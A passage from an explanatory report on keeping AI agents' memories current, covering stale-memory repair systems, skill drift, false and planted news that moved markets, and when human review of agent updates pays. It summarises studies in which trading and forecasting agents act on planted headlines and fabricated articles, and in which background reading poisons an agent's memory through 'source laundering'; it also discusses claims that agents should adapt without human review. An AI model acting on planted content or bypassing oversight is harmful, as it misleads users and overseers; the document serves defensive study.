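Special memory software did not solve the problem. Of five existing systems tested, all running on GPT-4o mini, every one except LightMem scored lower than GPT-4o mini did by itself. When new evidence arrived, LightMem's search for related memories found the outdated one in 60.5% of cases, but LightMem marked only 3.3% of the outdated entries it found as needing an update. Both versions then stayed in memory with nothing to show which was current. Even when LightMem later retrieved the new evidence, it answered incorrectly on 99% of the questions that contained a false assumption and 79% of those that required acting unasked.

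Chao and colleagues' own system, CUPMem, settles the matter when the new information arrives, before anyone asks a question:

1. It extracts possible changes from the new conversation, such as "the user has a broken leg".
2. It looks for older entries on the same subject, and on subjects the change could affect, such as travel and exercise.
3. A language model decides whether each of these entries still holds, is stale, has a replacement or has become uncertain.
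4. When a question comes, CUPMem answers from the entries that still hold. It treats stale ones as history, and doesn't let the model rely on an uncertain one.

CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, above every larger model in the test. Most of the gain came from noticing outdated beliefs and rejecting false assumptions. It scored only 37.5% on acting without being asked, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 63.0%, and this ability probably matters most for an agent that works alone. CUPMem's designers also wrote the test, though they fixed the list of subjects CUPMem tracks before the evaluation and built it separately from the list they used to generate scenarios.

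Some of the scenarios require a stronger conclusion than the evidence supports. In one, a user who has got used to life in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat. The test treats this as showing that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday. A careful assistant might mark the address as uncertain and ask. CUPMem has a status for uncertain facts, which makes it a better model for the refund agent than the test, which requires a new answer.

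### Comparing memory with what happens

An agent can also find out that a memory is wrong by acting on it. *GLOVE* (Yin and Du, 2026) presents a program that can be added to existing memory systems to compare their predictions with what the environment returns.

The agent stores each experience as a situation, an action and a result. Suppose that in 20 earlier cases, pressing "approve" in the shop's refund software opened the payment form, but today it opens a page that asks for a manager's code. GLOVE calculates how often this result appears among the stored ones. Here it never does, so GLOVE counts it as a surprise. One surprise could be a glitch, so GLOVE can wait for several in a row before responding. It then repeats the action a set number of times, deletes the old results and stores the new ones.

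The number of repeats depends on how variable the results are. Yin and Du prove that

n = 2(K ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε²

repeats are enough to estimate the probabilities of *K* possible results with a total error of at most ε, except with probability δ. For two possible results, an error of at most ten percentage points in each (ε = 0.2) and 95% confidence, this gives about 220 repeats. A standard sample-size calculation gives about 96, so the formula is cautious, but either number is large. If an action always has the same result, one repeat is enough. The method therefore suits buttons and routes better than customers' behaviour.

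Some actions, such as paying a refund, can't be repeated as a test. In those cases, GLOVE hides the contradicted memory and gathers evidence as similar situations come up. In a simulation with two changes, this method recovered by rounds 32 and 54, compared with rounds 26 and 45 when GLOVE could repeat actions freely.

### Visible and hidden drift

Yin and Du distinguish two types of change. In explicit drift, the action visibly leads to a different result, such as the page that asks for a manager's code. In implicit drift, the immediate result looks the same but has different consequences. For example, the refund software might still display "approved" while finance now rejects the payment a day later. GLOVE can detect this only if the rejection reaches the agent. If neither the result nor any later feedback changes, the agent can't detect the drift from its experience.

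In the tests of explicit drift, agents built up memories before the environment changed twice. The agents ran on GPT-4o in a simulated online shop and in a game about crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole. Before the changes, agents with a memory succeeded in 80% or 85% of rounds. The table shows their success after the changes, first without GLOVE and then with it.

| Memory system | Shop, first change | Shop, second change | Lake, first change | Lake, second change |
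|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 0% → 85% | 0% → 95% | 0% → 75% | 0% → 80% |
| MemoryBank | 20% → 90% | 20% → 85% | 0% → 70% | 45% → 65% |
| Voyager | 0% → 90% | 0% → 95% | 0% → 85% | 0% → 75% |
| Generative Agents | 0% → 95% | 0% → 95% | 15% → 80% | 0% → 85% |

An agent with no memory succeeded in 0% to 5% of rounds after these changes, so outdated memories were mostly no more useful than having no memory. Among the memory systems tested without GLOVE, MemoryBank did somewhat better because it gradually forgets old entries. In a third environment, where a car has to get up a hill, the changes hurt performance much less, so GLOVE had little to repair.

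In the shop's test of implicit drift, the four agents with outdated memories scored between 75 and 81.2, below the 87.5 of the agent without a memory. GLOVE raised three of the four to between 93.8 and 98.8 but left Generative Agents at 75. In the lake game, after the researchers reversed the rewards, GLOVE raised scores from 50–57.5 to 92.5–97.5.

Each success rate in the table comes from only 20 rounds. Yin and Du repeated one comparison ten times, using the lake game and a different model, Qwen3-30B. With plain retrieval, the average success rate after the second change was 0% without GLOVE and 75% with it. They also tested GLOVE on a real robot that had to find a blue block in a maze. After they swapped the blue block with a green one, a robot with fixed memories kept returning to the old location, while the one with GLOVE learned the new location.

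### Why the latest result can mislead

GLOVE succeeds and deletes old results, but a comparison in the same paper shows that overwriting is not enough. One alternative kept only the latest result for each action in each situation. In the lake game, the first change put a hole below one of the squares. The agent using this method fell in, stored the result, found another way and succeeded in 16 of 20 rounds, as many as GLOVE.

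The second change made it safe to move down again. GLOVE succeeded in 15 of 20 rounds, and the overwriting agent in none. The overwriting agent's latest result for moving down was a hole, so it never moved down in 381 moves and never learned that the hole had gone. Garivier and Moulines' players had the same problem with options they had given up on, and a refund agent that no longer sends parcels with Northline would have it too.

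Another alternative regularly cleared its memory. It tried moving down again, but it also lost memories that were still correct, and succeeded in only 7 of 20 rounds. GLOVE did better because it retested suspect memories and kept the rest. Its tests took extra moves, so the researchers also gave every method the same total of 310 moves after the first change. GLOVE succeeded 31 times, and the best alternative succeeded 18 times.

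Dating each entry would give an agent a reason to retest old ones. An agent that reads "down leads to a hole, last seen 200 moves ago" can tell that the entry may be out of date. Without the date, the entry would look as certain as when it was recorded.

### Checking the form of an update

L3M+P, a system by Agarwal and colleagues, helps a household robot keep track of where things are by storing a structured record of short statements, such as that the red pen is in Gary's hand. When somebody tells the robot that Gary has put the pen on the table in Alexander's bedroom, a language model proposes which statements to remove and which to add. A separate program then checks that each statement has a permitted form, for example that something described as being in a room is linked to a room. If the check fails, the model gets the error and tries again, and the record changes only after a proposal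 passes.

In a simulated household, the full system made 98% of updates correctly, compared with 96% without the check. With a simpler method of finding the relevant statements, the check raised accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. When the model received the entire record, accuracy was about the same with the check (71%) as without it (71.5%). The check therefore helped most when the model had suitable information but sometimes wrote the update wrongly.

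The check can't detect an update that has the right form but is false. In another simulation, some changes reported to the robot had not happened as described, so its tasks failed. For the refund agent, a similar check would reject "two weeks or so" as a limit and could reject −14, but it would accept 41 if the agent had misread 14. GLOVE tests whether a memory matches the world but not whether the entry is well formed, so an agent could use it together with this check, though neither protects against a false source.

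### Procedures go out of date with their tools

The refund agent's saved procedure might be to open a web address, log in, enter the order number and pay if the purchase is recent enough. A new login page would break the procedure even if the refund policy stayed the same. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls this skill drift, which happens when a procedure that was correct when written silently becomes wrong as its environment changes.

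*SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), another survey, notes that saved code stops working when the software or screens it relies on change, and that hardly any systems check for this in advance. Nearly all the work it reviewed dates from before March 2025, and some newer systems do check. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) describes a marketplace for saved web procedures and reports that the marketplace's software tests them every six hours and flags any whose responses have lost a field or changed type. This is the developers' own account, and they had not yet finished a rule for automatically retiring procedures that fail repeatedly.

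Many of the addresses and numbers in a procedure don't affect what the agent does, so checking all of them can cause false alarms. For example, the agent may use the 60 in the payment step but not a comment that the limit was 90 days until 2024. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents SkillGuard, a program that first decides which details a procedure depends on and then checks only those. It raised no false alarms in 599 cases where nothing relevant had changed, while a program that checked every detail had a false alarm rate of 40%. But SkillGuard found at most 76% of the known changes, and 24% with the weakest of five models.

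SkillGuard checked 49 real procedures for software work without being told what had changed. By the paper's count, 22 were already out of date. SkillGuard flagged 14, 12 of them correctly, and missed the other ten out-of-date procedures. The lack of a flag is therefore weak evidence that a procedure still works.

Once the program has found a problem, the success of the repair depends heavily on what the repair request includes. A model told only that the procedure was stale repaired it in 10% of cases. The rate rose to 60% when the request described the change, and to 78% when it also identified the assumption that had failed, though the difference between 60% and 78% could be due to chance in the study's sample. Changes to how a user logs in were the hardest to repair. All three attempts failed, perhaps because these changes require new steps rather than a new value. An agent that updates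 its refund procedure should therefore receive the old refund limit, the new one and the step that uses it. After a change to the login page, it should also try the new procedure on a test order.

### When two sources disagree

Suppose the policy page gives a limit of 14 days, but the shop's checkout page still lists 60. If the managers have made the policy page the authoritative source, the agent should record the 14-day limit in its notes, even if it read the checkout page more recently. It should also record that the checkout page differs, since customers may have relied on the 60-day limit. Procedures can conflict too, and Jiang and colleagues found that current systems lack an explicit rule for choosing between them. These systems typically pick the procedure whose description best matches the task, or leave the choice to the model.

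If neither page clearly outranks the other, the agent can mark the limit as uncertain, as CUPMem would, and continue with most of its work. A ten-day-old purchase qualifies under both limits, and a 70-day-old one under neither. Only refunds for purchases between 15 and 60 days old have to wait while the agent asks which page is right. If both limits are equally likely, waiting is cheaper, because following the old limit for a day would cost the shop $10 on average, while holding refunds for a day costs about $3 by annoying customers.

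### When the change may be temporary

If a user stops cycling to work because of a broken leg, the agent could suspend the cycling habit and set a date to ask about it again. Deleting the habit or marking it permanently stale would be a mistake, because the user may be cycling again in a few months.

The shop's agent can treat a postal strike the same way, by suspending the procedure for sending return labels, noting the reason and checking every day whether the strike is over. If the managers announce that the 14-day limit is a trial until April 30, the agent can store the end date and open the page again on May 1, since they may extend the trial. If the page gives no end date, the agent should store the new limit without one and keep checking the page as usual.

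### When the evidence comes from the agent's own actions

The agent that never moved down had stopped collecting evidence about the route it avoided. An agent can also create misleading evidence by testing too much. Suppose it suspects that the refund software has changed, and tries to log in ten times within a minute. The software may lock the account, and every further attempt will then give the same error because of the lockout, whether or not the software has changed. Yin and Du's formula assumes that the tests don't affect each other, so the agent should space them out, or use a second account to see whether the error appears there too.

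The agent can also mistake its own writing for confirmation. If it searches past conversations for the refund limit and finds "14 days" in five of them, all five may be its own replies, written after it misread the policy page once. Each stored entry should therefore record its original source, such as "policy page, read on April 8". Entries copied from the agent's earlier replies would then trace back to a single reading, which the agent could verify by reopening the page.

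## Acting on false, old or planted reports

The false headlines in the refund agent's news feed have so far been honest mistakes, which appeared on about one ordinary day in 20. Reports can mislead an agent in three ways. A report can be false, as when a journalist misreads a press release and writes that the refund limit is now 30 days. It can be true but old. The shop's limit was 90 days until 2024, and an article from that year could reappear under today's date. Or somebody can plant a report, publishing it so that people or agents will act on it. For example, a customer who wants to return a four-month-old lamp would gain from an article announcing a 180-day limit.

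Reading more doesn't correct a misleading report the way further observations correct a false alarm caused by chance, because every article copied from the report repeats its error. Planted reports also don't arrive at a steady rate, since whoever plants them chooses how many to plant and when.

In the news feed example, three independent headlines made a policy change 99.5% likely. Suppose that somebody also plants three false headlines on 1% of days. Honest mistakes would produce three false headlines on only one ordinary day in 8,000, so nearly all false sets of three are now planted. The agent can't tell them from real ones, so three headlines now make a change only 71% likely, well below the 94% needed to justify updating the rule without seeing the policy page.

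### Three reports that moved markets

Stock markets provide the best record of what happens when many readers, including some machines, act on news within minutes.

On September 7, 2008, Google's news crawler found a new link among the most popular business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. The link led to a December 2002 article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. The article had no date of its own, and the top of the page displayed the current date, so Google News indexed it as new (Cohen, 2008, *Update on United Airlines story*). According to the *Columbia Journalism Review*, the article did no harm for about 33 hours. Then, at 10:53 on Monday morning, an employee of a financial information firm sent a summary of it to Bloomberg terminals.

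Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009) reconstruct what followed in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*. United's shares, which had been trading at $11.85, began to fall sharply at about 10:57 and reached $3.00 at 11:00. They were back at about $8 when Nasdaq halted trading at 11:07, and United's denial appeared at 11:16. Trading resumed at 12:30 near $11.25, and the shares closed 11.2% below Friday's price. The researchers estimate that the shares took until the seventh day to return to the level they would have had without the article. Four other airlines' shares also fell 26% to 32% at their lowest that morning. Investors who had sold United at the bottom kept their losses because Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco*.

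A careful reader could have seen that the article was old, because it gave United's share price as 97 cents when the shares were trading at about $12.

Hackers planted the second report on April 23, 2013, when they used the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) to announce that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. KQED gives the time as 1:07 p.m. The Dow Jones index fell about 1% within minutes and had fully recovered four minutes later, according to The Trade. The AP's own news wire never carried the message, as DW's *Hoax AP tweet causes panic* points out, so anyone who checked the wire had reason to doubt the tweet.

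The third report was false, and nobody has established where it came from. On April 7, 2025, at about 8:30 a.m., a Fox News host asked the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause in new tariffs. Hassett gave a noncommittal answer. *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause* (Czopek, 2025) reports that share prices started to climb at 10:09, and that two minutes later a small account on X wrote that Hassett had said the president was considering a pause. An account with 850,000 followers repeated the claim at 10:13. Its owner later said the market movement had made the headline seem credible.

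CNBC then displayed the claim on screen because an employee wrongly believed that somebody had confirmed it, according to Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash*. Reuters distributed the claim at 10:20, citing CNBC. At 10:33, CNBC reported that the White House had dismissed it as "fake news". In the meantime, the S&P 500 had risen by more than 7% and then lost nearly all of the gain (Roberts, 2025, *False report of Trump considering a 90-day tariff pause*).

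An agent that counted the two X accounts, CNBC, Reuters and the rising market as five independent pieces of evidence would have been almost certain of the pause, although all five may have had the same unknown origin. The denial went out of date on April 9, when the president announced a 90-day delay for most countries, so an agent should have recorded the denial with its date, like any other fact.

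There seems to be no reliable figure for how much of the trading was automated in any of these cases. After the United episode, The Honolulu Advertiser wrote of "massive automatic selloffs", but no measurement supports this claim. The Conversation's *Why the AP hack is likely to happen again* calls it unclear whether trading software caused the fall in 2013, and adds that human traders were also to blame. People played a part in 2008 and 2025, when a researcher, the owners of X accounts and television staff passed on the reports.

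In each case, a source that could settle the question was available within half an hour. Traders may be unwilling to wait that long, because prices could have moved by then. The refund agent can wait, because half an hour on an old policy costs the shop about 42 cents, less than the 50 cents it costs to open the policy page.

### Trading agents given fake headlines

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, gave three language models a position of 300 shares and asked each for an order to buy, sell or hold. Some prompts included an unsourced headline saying that the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, was investigating the company. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash sold every time they saw this headline, and GPT-5.6 Luna sold in 77% of cases. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the whole position. Luna never traded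 without the headline. The models could not look the headline up, so the test doesn't show whether they would have checked it, but they could have waited by choosing to hold.

The researchers also tried four real hoaxes, including the 2013 AP message, in which they changed only "Barack Obama" to "the President". On the AP message, DeepSeek sold in 99% of its decisions and Gemini in 96%. Luna's caution depended on the kind of report. It nearly always held on the AP message and on a fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, usually explaining that the news needed confirmation. But it sold every time on a fake company press release, as did DeepSeek and Gemini.

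When the researchers put Obama's name back, Gemini sold in only 28% of decisions, and most of its other replies mentioned the 2013 hack or called the message a hoax. It apparently relied on its training data about the incident instead of judging the message on its merits. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look more careful than it would be with a new hoax.

*TradeTrap* (2025) found smaller effects. When it fed coordinated fake news to a trading agent, the agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. A second agent with a fixed decision procedure lost less. The paper attributes the smaller loss to the procedure's structure, because the false stories still influenced that agent's decisions.

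### Research agents that find the false article

A single false article can reverse a research agent's forecast, even though the agent reads many articles before it answers. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested systems that search the news to make forecasts. They wrote one false article for each of 183 questions about stocks and 308 from prediction markets, and kept everything in a closed archive. When they placed the article among the passages a model read, 82% of the stock forecasts that had pointed the other way switched to the article's side, as did 74% of the prediction-market forecasts. Rerunning the stock forecasts without a false article reversed 17% of them. In a separate comparison on stocks, a false article changed 64% of decisions and a genuine new article changed 22%, so most of the effect came from the false claim.

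The researchers then let the systems search for themselves. A system that searched once found the false article in 17% of runs. The researchers also rebuilt two leading forecasting systems, the AIA Forecaster and xAI's Grok system, from published descriptions. These systems make many searches in different words, and they found the article in 88% and 90% of runs. A more thorough search is therefore more likely to find planted reports as well as genuine ones.

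Reading more weakened the article's influence. When all systems received the article and used the same three models, the AIA Forecaster reversed 54% of forecasts that opposed the article, compared with 80% for systems that searched once. In 29% of the runs with a false article, the AIA Forecaster's supervisor, a model that reviews the other agents' forecasts, noted that the event rested on one report or was missing from other coverage. But it replaced the average forecast in only 10 of 300 runs, because the rules allowed this only when it was highly confident in its own forecast.

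Models also did badly when asked directly whether a passage was fabricated. They flagged 98% of the false articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones, probably because both described events after their knowledge cutoff. At these rates, if one article in 100 were false, only about 2% of the flagged articles would be false.

An operator monitoring accuracy would have missed the harm. Forecasts on the stock questions were right 52% of the time, compared with 48% before, because two opposite effects cancelled out. Accuracy rose from 46% to 86% when the false article happened to point the right way and fell from 50% to 15% when it pointed the wrong way. A running sum of errors, like the one for finance's rejections, would not have raised an alarm, even though the forecasts were following the planted articles.

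### When background reading becomes memory

The forecasting systems don't retain a false article after they answer, but an agent with a memory can carry it into later work, especially if a heartbeat makes the agent read in the background while nobody is watching.

Zhang and colleagues studied this in OpenClaw, whose heartbeats share the user's session. They built a closed replica of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, so that no real agent or user would see the false posts. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read posts there during heartbeats. The nine test cases covered three areas:

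- **Software:** a post recommended a version with a known security flaw.
- **Finance:** a post promoted the riskier of two fictional investment services.
- **Academic references:** a post cited a paper that didn't exist.

The researchers tracked each false claim from exposure to memory to behaviour. First, they gave the agent a related task straight after the heartbeat. When a moderator had written the post and every comment agreed with it, the agent with a bold personality was misled in 61% of cases, the highest rate. The sceptical agent was misled in 17% of cases in the same conditions, and the average for all five agents was 47%. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the poster's rank. Giving the agents a web search tool lowered the average only to 44%, partly because they didn't always use it.

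The researchers then had a user make some ordinary requests and ask the agent to save what it had learned, before setting the task in a new session. In one version, the agent had read only the false post, and in the other it had browsed a page where the false post was one of 20. The table gives the results without web search.

| How the user asked the agent to save | Saved, false post alone | Misled later, false post alone | Saved, one post in 20 | Misled later, one post in 20 |
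|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't ask | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Asked for a full review of the session | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

The peak rates of 91% and 76% therefore apply to an agent that had read a single post and then received a very thorough request to save. The 76% is 34 of 45 runs, from five agents on nine cases each. Web search lowered that rate to 42%. The 18% in the last column is probably closer to ordinary use, though a user who never asks for a full review would see a lower rate.

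These figures all come from one version of OpenClaw, from January 24, 2026, running one small model. OpenClaw's developers later proposed removing heartbeats from the session record when they found nothing. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't eliminate the risk, because background reading still shares a session with the user's conversation.

### Why losing the origin matters most

When a user asks an agent to search, the answer usually includes a reference, so the user can see when advice comes from a stranger's post. In the heartbeat study, however, the agent could save a claim without its source, and when the claim came up again, it looked like the agent's own knowledge. Zhang and colleagues call this "source laundering".

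Suppose the refund agent reads a forum post during a heartbeat and notes "customers have 180 days". If the note doesn't include its source, it looks the same as one copied from the policy page, so the agent has no reason to trust it less. The agent also can't find the notes that depend on the post if the forum deletes it as a hoax. Writing "180 days, forum post by an unknown user, read May 2, not confirmed" would avoid both problems.

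Most other defences therefore need a record of where each fact came from. Even confirmation does, since the agent has to know which facts still need it. This conclusion is reasoned from how the systems work. Zhang and colleagues proposed recording the source of each memory but did not test how much it would help. Recording the source may not be enough by itself, since the models in Ahmed and colleagues' tests made little use of the date on an outdated document. A false report can also come from a genuine source, as with the AP's account in 2013.

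There is less evidence about slow harm from agents that update themselves without review. Wang and Saxena read the published code of seven trading systems and found that four save memories and reuse them without checking their content. One keeps a log of past decisions and lessons. False content from outside could enter this log, and the agent could later treat it as its own experience. They did not measure any resulting losses.

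Such harm could be hard to notice because false notes build up slowly. If the refund agent saves ten facts a day from its background reading and 1% are false, it will add one false note about every ten days and have about 36 after a year. If it stops using any note that it hasn't confirmed within 30 days, it will have about three in use at a time.

### Matching defences to failures

Each defence works against a particular failure, and few have been through a realistic test.

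| Failure | Defence | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An old report looks new | Keep the date of the event and the date when the rule stops applying | Models used old documents much better with an end date, but the tests didn't involve resurfaced news |
| A stranger's claim looks like the agent's own knowledge | Keep the origin with every fact | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues, not tested |
| A false or planted report looks credible | Confirm it at the authoritative source | Wang and Saxena simulated a simpler rule that requires a second source |
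| Background reading affects the user's conversation | Read in a separate session | Proposed by Zhang and colleagues, not tested |
| A mistake does great damage before anyone corrects it | Limit the speed and size of actions | Tested by Wang and Saxena in a simulated market |

A separate background session should keep false claims out of the current conversation, but it won't be enough if that session can write to the memory the conversation uses. The agent could save what it reads in the background session to a list of unconfirmed claims, and move a claim to its main notes only after checking it.

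Wang and Saxena's simulated market shows that confirmation and limits complement each other. Its 400 agents each held 300 shares and traded as the language models had in the earlier test. The researchers tried three controls. The first let agents act on a headline only if a second source confirmed it. The second capped each agent's holding and stopped the agent from trading once it had lost 3%. The third froze all new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall, without waiting for a model's decision. The table gives the average deepest price fall with agents that traded like DeepSeek, after a fake headline and after two large sales by other traders.

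| | Fake headline | Large sale | Very large sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Holding and loss limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three controls | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

Requiring a second source worked perfectly against the fake headline, but only because the researchers assumed that no second source would repeat it. Several sources did repeat it on April 7, 2025. When the researchers assumed instead that the rule failed for half of the agents, 88% of runs ended in a crash. After they added the freeze and the limits, no runs ended in a crash. These two controls depend only on prices and holdings, so they work whether or not the agent recognises a false report.

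The effect of a limit depends on its design. When the researchers had agents sell automatically after a loss, instead of freezing their trading, the first sales pushed down the price and triggered more sales, and most of the simulated shocks became much worse. The freeze also sometimes stopped trading when nothing was wrong, between 0.6 and 2.4 times an hour for the two models that traded in calm markets.

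The refund agent could be limited to five refunds a day under any rule it hasn't confirmed. Suppose a planted article convinces it that customers have 180 days to claim a refund, and they make 20 claims an hour under this false rule. At $20 each, the shop would lose $1,200 in three hours without the cap and $100 with it. If the rule were real, the cap would cause little delay, since the agent could lift it by checking the policy page.

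Zhang and Stadie tested two further defences for agents that rely on news. The first uses a model to remove passages it classifies as fabricated. It cut reversals from 74% to 23%, but also discarded 34% of genuine passages and 47% of genuine new articles. The second divides the archive into eight parts and takes the median of separate forecasts from each, so that one false article can affect only one forecast. It cut reversals from 82% to 14% on the stock questions. Each defence failed on its own against planted material designed to get past it. Together they withstood four planted articles but not sixteen. The combination also discarded 39% of genuine news and used 48 model calls instead of one. An agent that searches the open web can't divide it into parts, so it can use only the first defence.

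Some operators have a second model check whether each action fits the agent's task. In Ge's tests, such checks blocked at least 93% of harmful actions caused by hidden instructions or poisoned documents. They may be less useful against an ordinary false report, because a refund under a false limit still looks like the agent's normal work. Ge also recommends keeping an action log that the agent can't alter, which was missing from the OpenClaw version he examined. If the shop had such a log and also recorded where each rule came from, it could find every refund that the agent had paid because of the planted article.

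## When a person should review a detected change

Human review means that a person decides what to do about a detected change before the agent updates its knowledge or acts on it. A person can use a log to find the refunds the agent paid because of a planted article, but only after the money has gone. Someone who checked the supposed 180-day limit first might have stopped the agent from paying them. Review also delays genuine changes, so it isn't worth doing for every change.

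### The argument for leaving people out

Seedat and colleagues devote only one sentence to the claim that adaptation must be autonomous to scale. A full argument for it needs three premises: changes come faster than people can read about them, delay does more harm than error, and errors can be seen and undone. If all three are true of a change, a reviewer would only slow the agent down.

Whether people can keep up with changes depends on how many facts the agent relies on. The shop's refund policy changes about 12 times a year, so at 15 minutes a review, a person would spend three hours a year on it. An agent that relied on 2,000 such facts would find about 67 changes a day, and reviewing them would take 17 hours. But a person can review the important changes without reading everything. Canada's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) is a government service that watches the world's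 news for outbreaks and other health threats. It collects about 7,000 articles a day, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *Interim report for the review of the Global Public Health Intelligence Network* (2021). Software discards half of them, analysts look through the other 3,500, and 5 to 10 normally reach a daily report. A person could easily have reviewed the service's alerts, which are urgent messages about a single event, because it sent out only 21 to 90 of them in most years of the decade before the review.

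The premise about delay fails for the refund agent, which loses $20 for each day on an old policy and $300 for a wrong update. Defenders of autonomy can reply that other delays do far more harm, such as when an agent keeps recommending a medicine that its maker has recalled. Human reviewers also aren't always available. GPHIN's analysts were on duty for 100 of the 168 hours in a week, with nobody working from midnight on Friday until 2 p.m. on Sunday. But the agent can often respond to a suspected change without adopting it. It could stop recommending the medicine until a person is back on Sunday afternoon to decide what to recommend instead.

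Errors are often hard to see. The forecasting agents that followed planted articles were about as accurate overall as before, and a customer whom the refund agent wrongly turns away may simply shop elsewhere. Operators can still make more errors reversible, for example by keeping old entries in memory or holding payments for a day. This works well for records, but less well once the money is in a customer's account or the customer has left.

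Seedat and colleagues don't in fact leave people out. An appendix to their paper lists five risks of agents that manage their own data, with a brief remedy for each:

- **Loss of control:** an agent may pursue goals its operators didn't intend, so they should set guardrails and decide when a person must be involved.
- **Bias:** an agent may choose sources on skewed assumptions, so people should guide its initial assumptions and sources.
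- **Working outside its field:** a biomedical agent may misread a legal document, so operators should restrict the sources it can use.
- **Privacy:** an agent may collect personal data unlawfully, so it should work within the law and leave out or anonymise sensitive data.
- **Poisoned or false information:** operators should use safeguards such as anomaly detection and keep a record of where data came from.

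The first two remedies put people back in the process, which limits the claim about scaling. The paper doesn't explain which decisions a person should make or what to do when the person is slow. It does give an example of an expert preventing the opposite mistake, discarding a real change. A trader may recognise a sudden crash as genuine when an agent would have removed it from the data as an outlier.

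The three premises are true of some changes and false of others, so the shop needs a way to sort them.

### When review is worth its cost

Suppose the policy page is down and the agent has seen two independent headlines about a new limit. In the news feed example, two such headlines made a change 92% likely. An employee could phone the managers but might not reach them until tomorrow. Let *p* be the probability that the change is real, *H* the harm of acting on a false change, and *D* the harm of delaying action on a real one. The reviewer catches a share *d* of false changes, and each review takes time worth *R*.

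If the agent acts at once, its average loss is

(1 − p)H.

If it waits for the reviewer, it pays for the delay when the change is real, suffers the harm when the change is false and the reviewer misses it, and pays for the reviewer's time in every case:

pD + (1 − p)(1 − d)H + R.

Subtracting one from the other shows that review pays when

(1 − p)·d·H > p·D + R.

The left side is the average harm that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs. With *p* = 0.92, *d* = 0.8, *D* = $20 and *R* = $15, the right side is $33.40. If acting on a false change would do $5,000 of harm, review prevents $320 of it on average and is worthwhile. If the harm would be $50, review prevents only $3.20 on average. Review breaks even when the harm would be about $522.

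The next table gives the break-even harm at other probabilities, both for a careful reviewer and for one who catches only a fifth of false changes.

| Probability that the change is real | Review pays above this harm, if the reviewer catches 80% | If the reviewer catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 38% (one headline) | $46 | $182 |
| 71% (three headlines, some planted) | $126 | $503 |
| 92% (two independent headlines) | $522 | $2,088 |
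| 99.5% (three independent headlines) | $8,725 | $34,900 |

A wrong refund limit does $300 of harm, so at 92% the shop shouldn't pay for a review. Once the page is back, the agent should check it, which may leave little for a reviewer to catch. A reviewer is more useful when no page settles the matter, or when the page is unclear about something important, such as whether a new limit covers earlier purchases.

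The rule also gives a deadline. With $5,000 at stake, waiting costs $18.40 a day on average, so review is worthwhile as long as the answer comes within about 16 days. With $1,000 at stake, the answer has to come within two and a half days. The agent therefore needs an instruction for what to do if nobody answers by then.

The formula assumes that the reviewer never rejects a real change, but an overcautious reviewer can easily make review cost more than it saves. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 5% of real changes, and each mistake costs $600 by leaving the shop on the old policy for a month, the cost of review rises by 0.92 × 0.05 × $600, or $27.60. The break-even harm then rises from $522 to about $950.

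### Canada's missing alerts

At GPHIN, a review requirement may have stopped nearly all alerts. Each alert was an email with a copy of a news article and a note on how far to trust the source, sent to about 450 subscribers in Canada and 520 abroad. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2021) found that from 2018 analysts needed senior management's approval to send one. GPHIN issued between 21 and 61 alerts a year from 2015 to 2018, and one in 2019, about an Ebola-like illness in Uganda.

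The independent review panel's reports confirm most of this account, but with less certainty about the cause. In its interim report, the panel concluded that somebody had directed a pause in the alerts, and that the agency had raised the level of approval and later lowered it at least once. The panel found no document showing who asked for this, when or why. *Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) Independent Review Panel Final Report* (Bloodworth, Breton and Gully, 2021) dates a poorly communicated change of approvals to early 2019, not 2018. The pause could explain part of the fall, and so could confusion, which the Auditor General mentioned to members of Parliament, according to openparliament.ca.

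The agency sent no alert about COVID-19 either, but the approval rule did not block one. Agency officials told the auditors that the analysts never proposed an alert, and that none was needed because other international sources had already shared the news. The agency's own criteria called for an alert about an unusual event with the potential for serious spread. Analysts may have stopped proposing alerts because approval had become so hard to get, though neither the auditors nor the panel established this.

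The missing alert probably didn't delay Canada's response. An analyst spotted the outbreak at 10:30 p.m. on December 30, 2019, and the next morning's daily report included it. The agency's president and its chief public health officer acted on January 1. Bloodworth and colleagues saw no evidence that the service could have detected the outbreak earlier, and two other monitoring systems found it on the same day. But the daily report went only to readers in Canada. Subscribers abroad depended on alerts, and nobody told them that the procedure had changed, so they could easily have taken the lack of an alert to mean there was little to report.

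Review also did some good. The panel learned that staff withdrew one alert while it awaited approval, because new information cast doubt on the report behind it. They dropped another because local health authorities were already reporting the event. The agency's director general stopped a third without giving a reason. Some managers worried that readers would see an alert as the Canadian government's official position.

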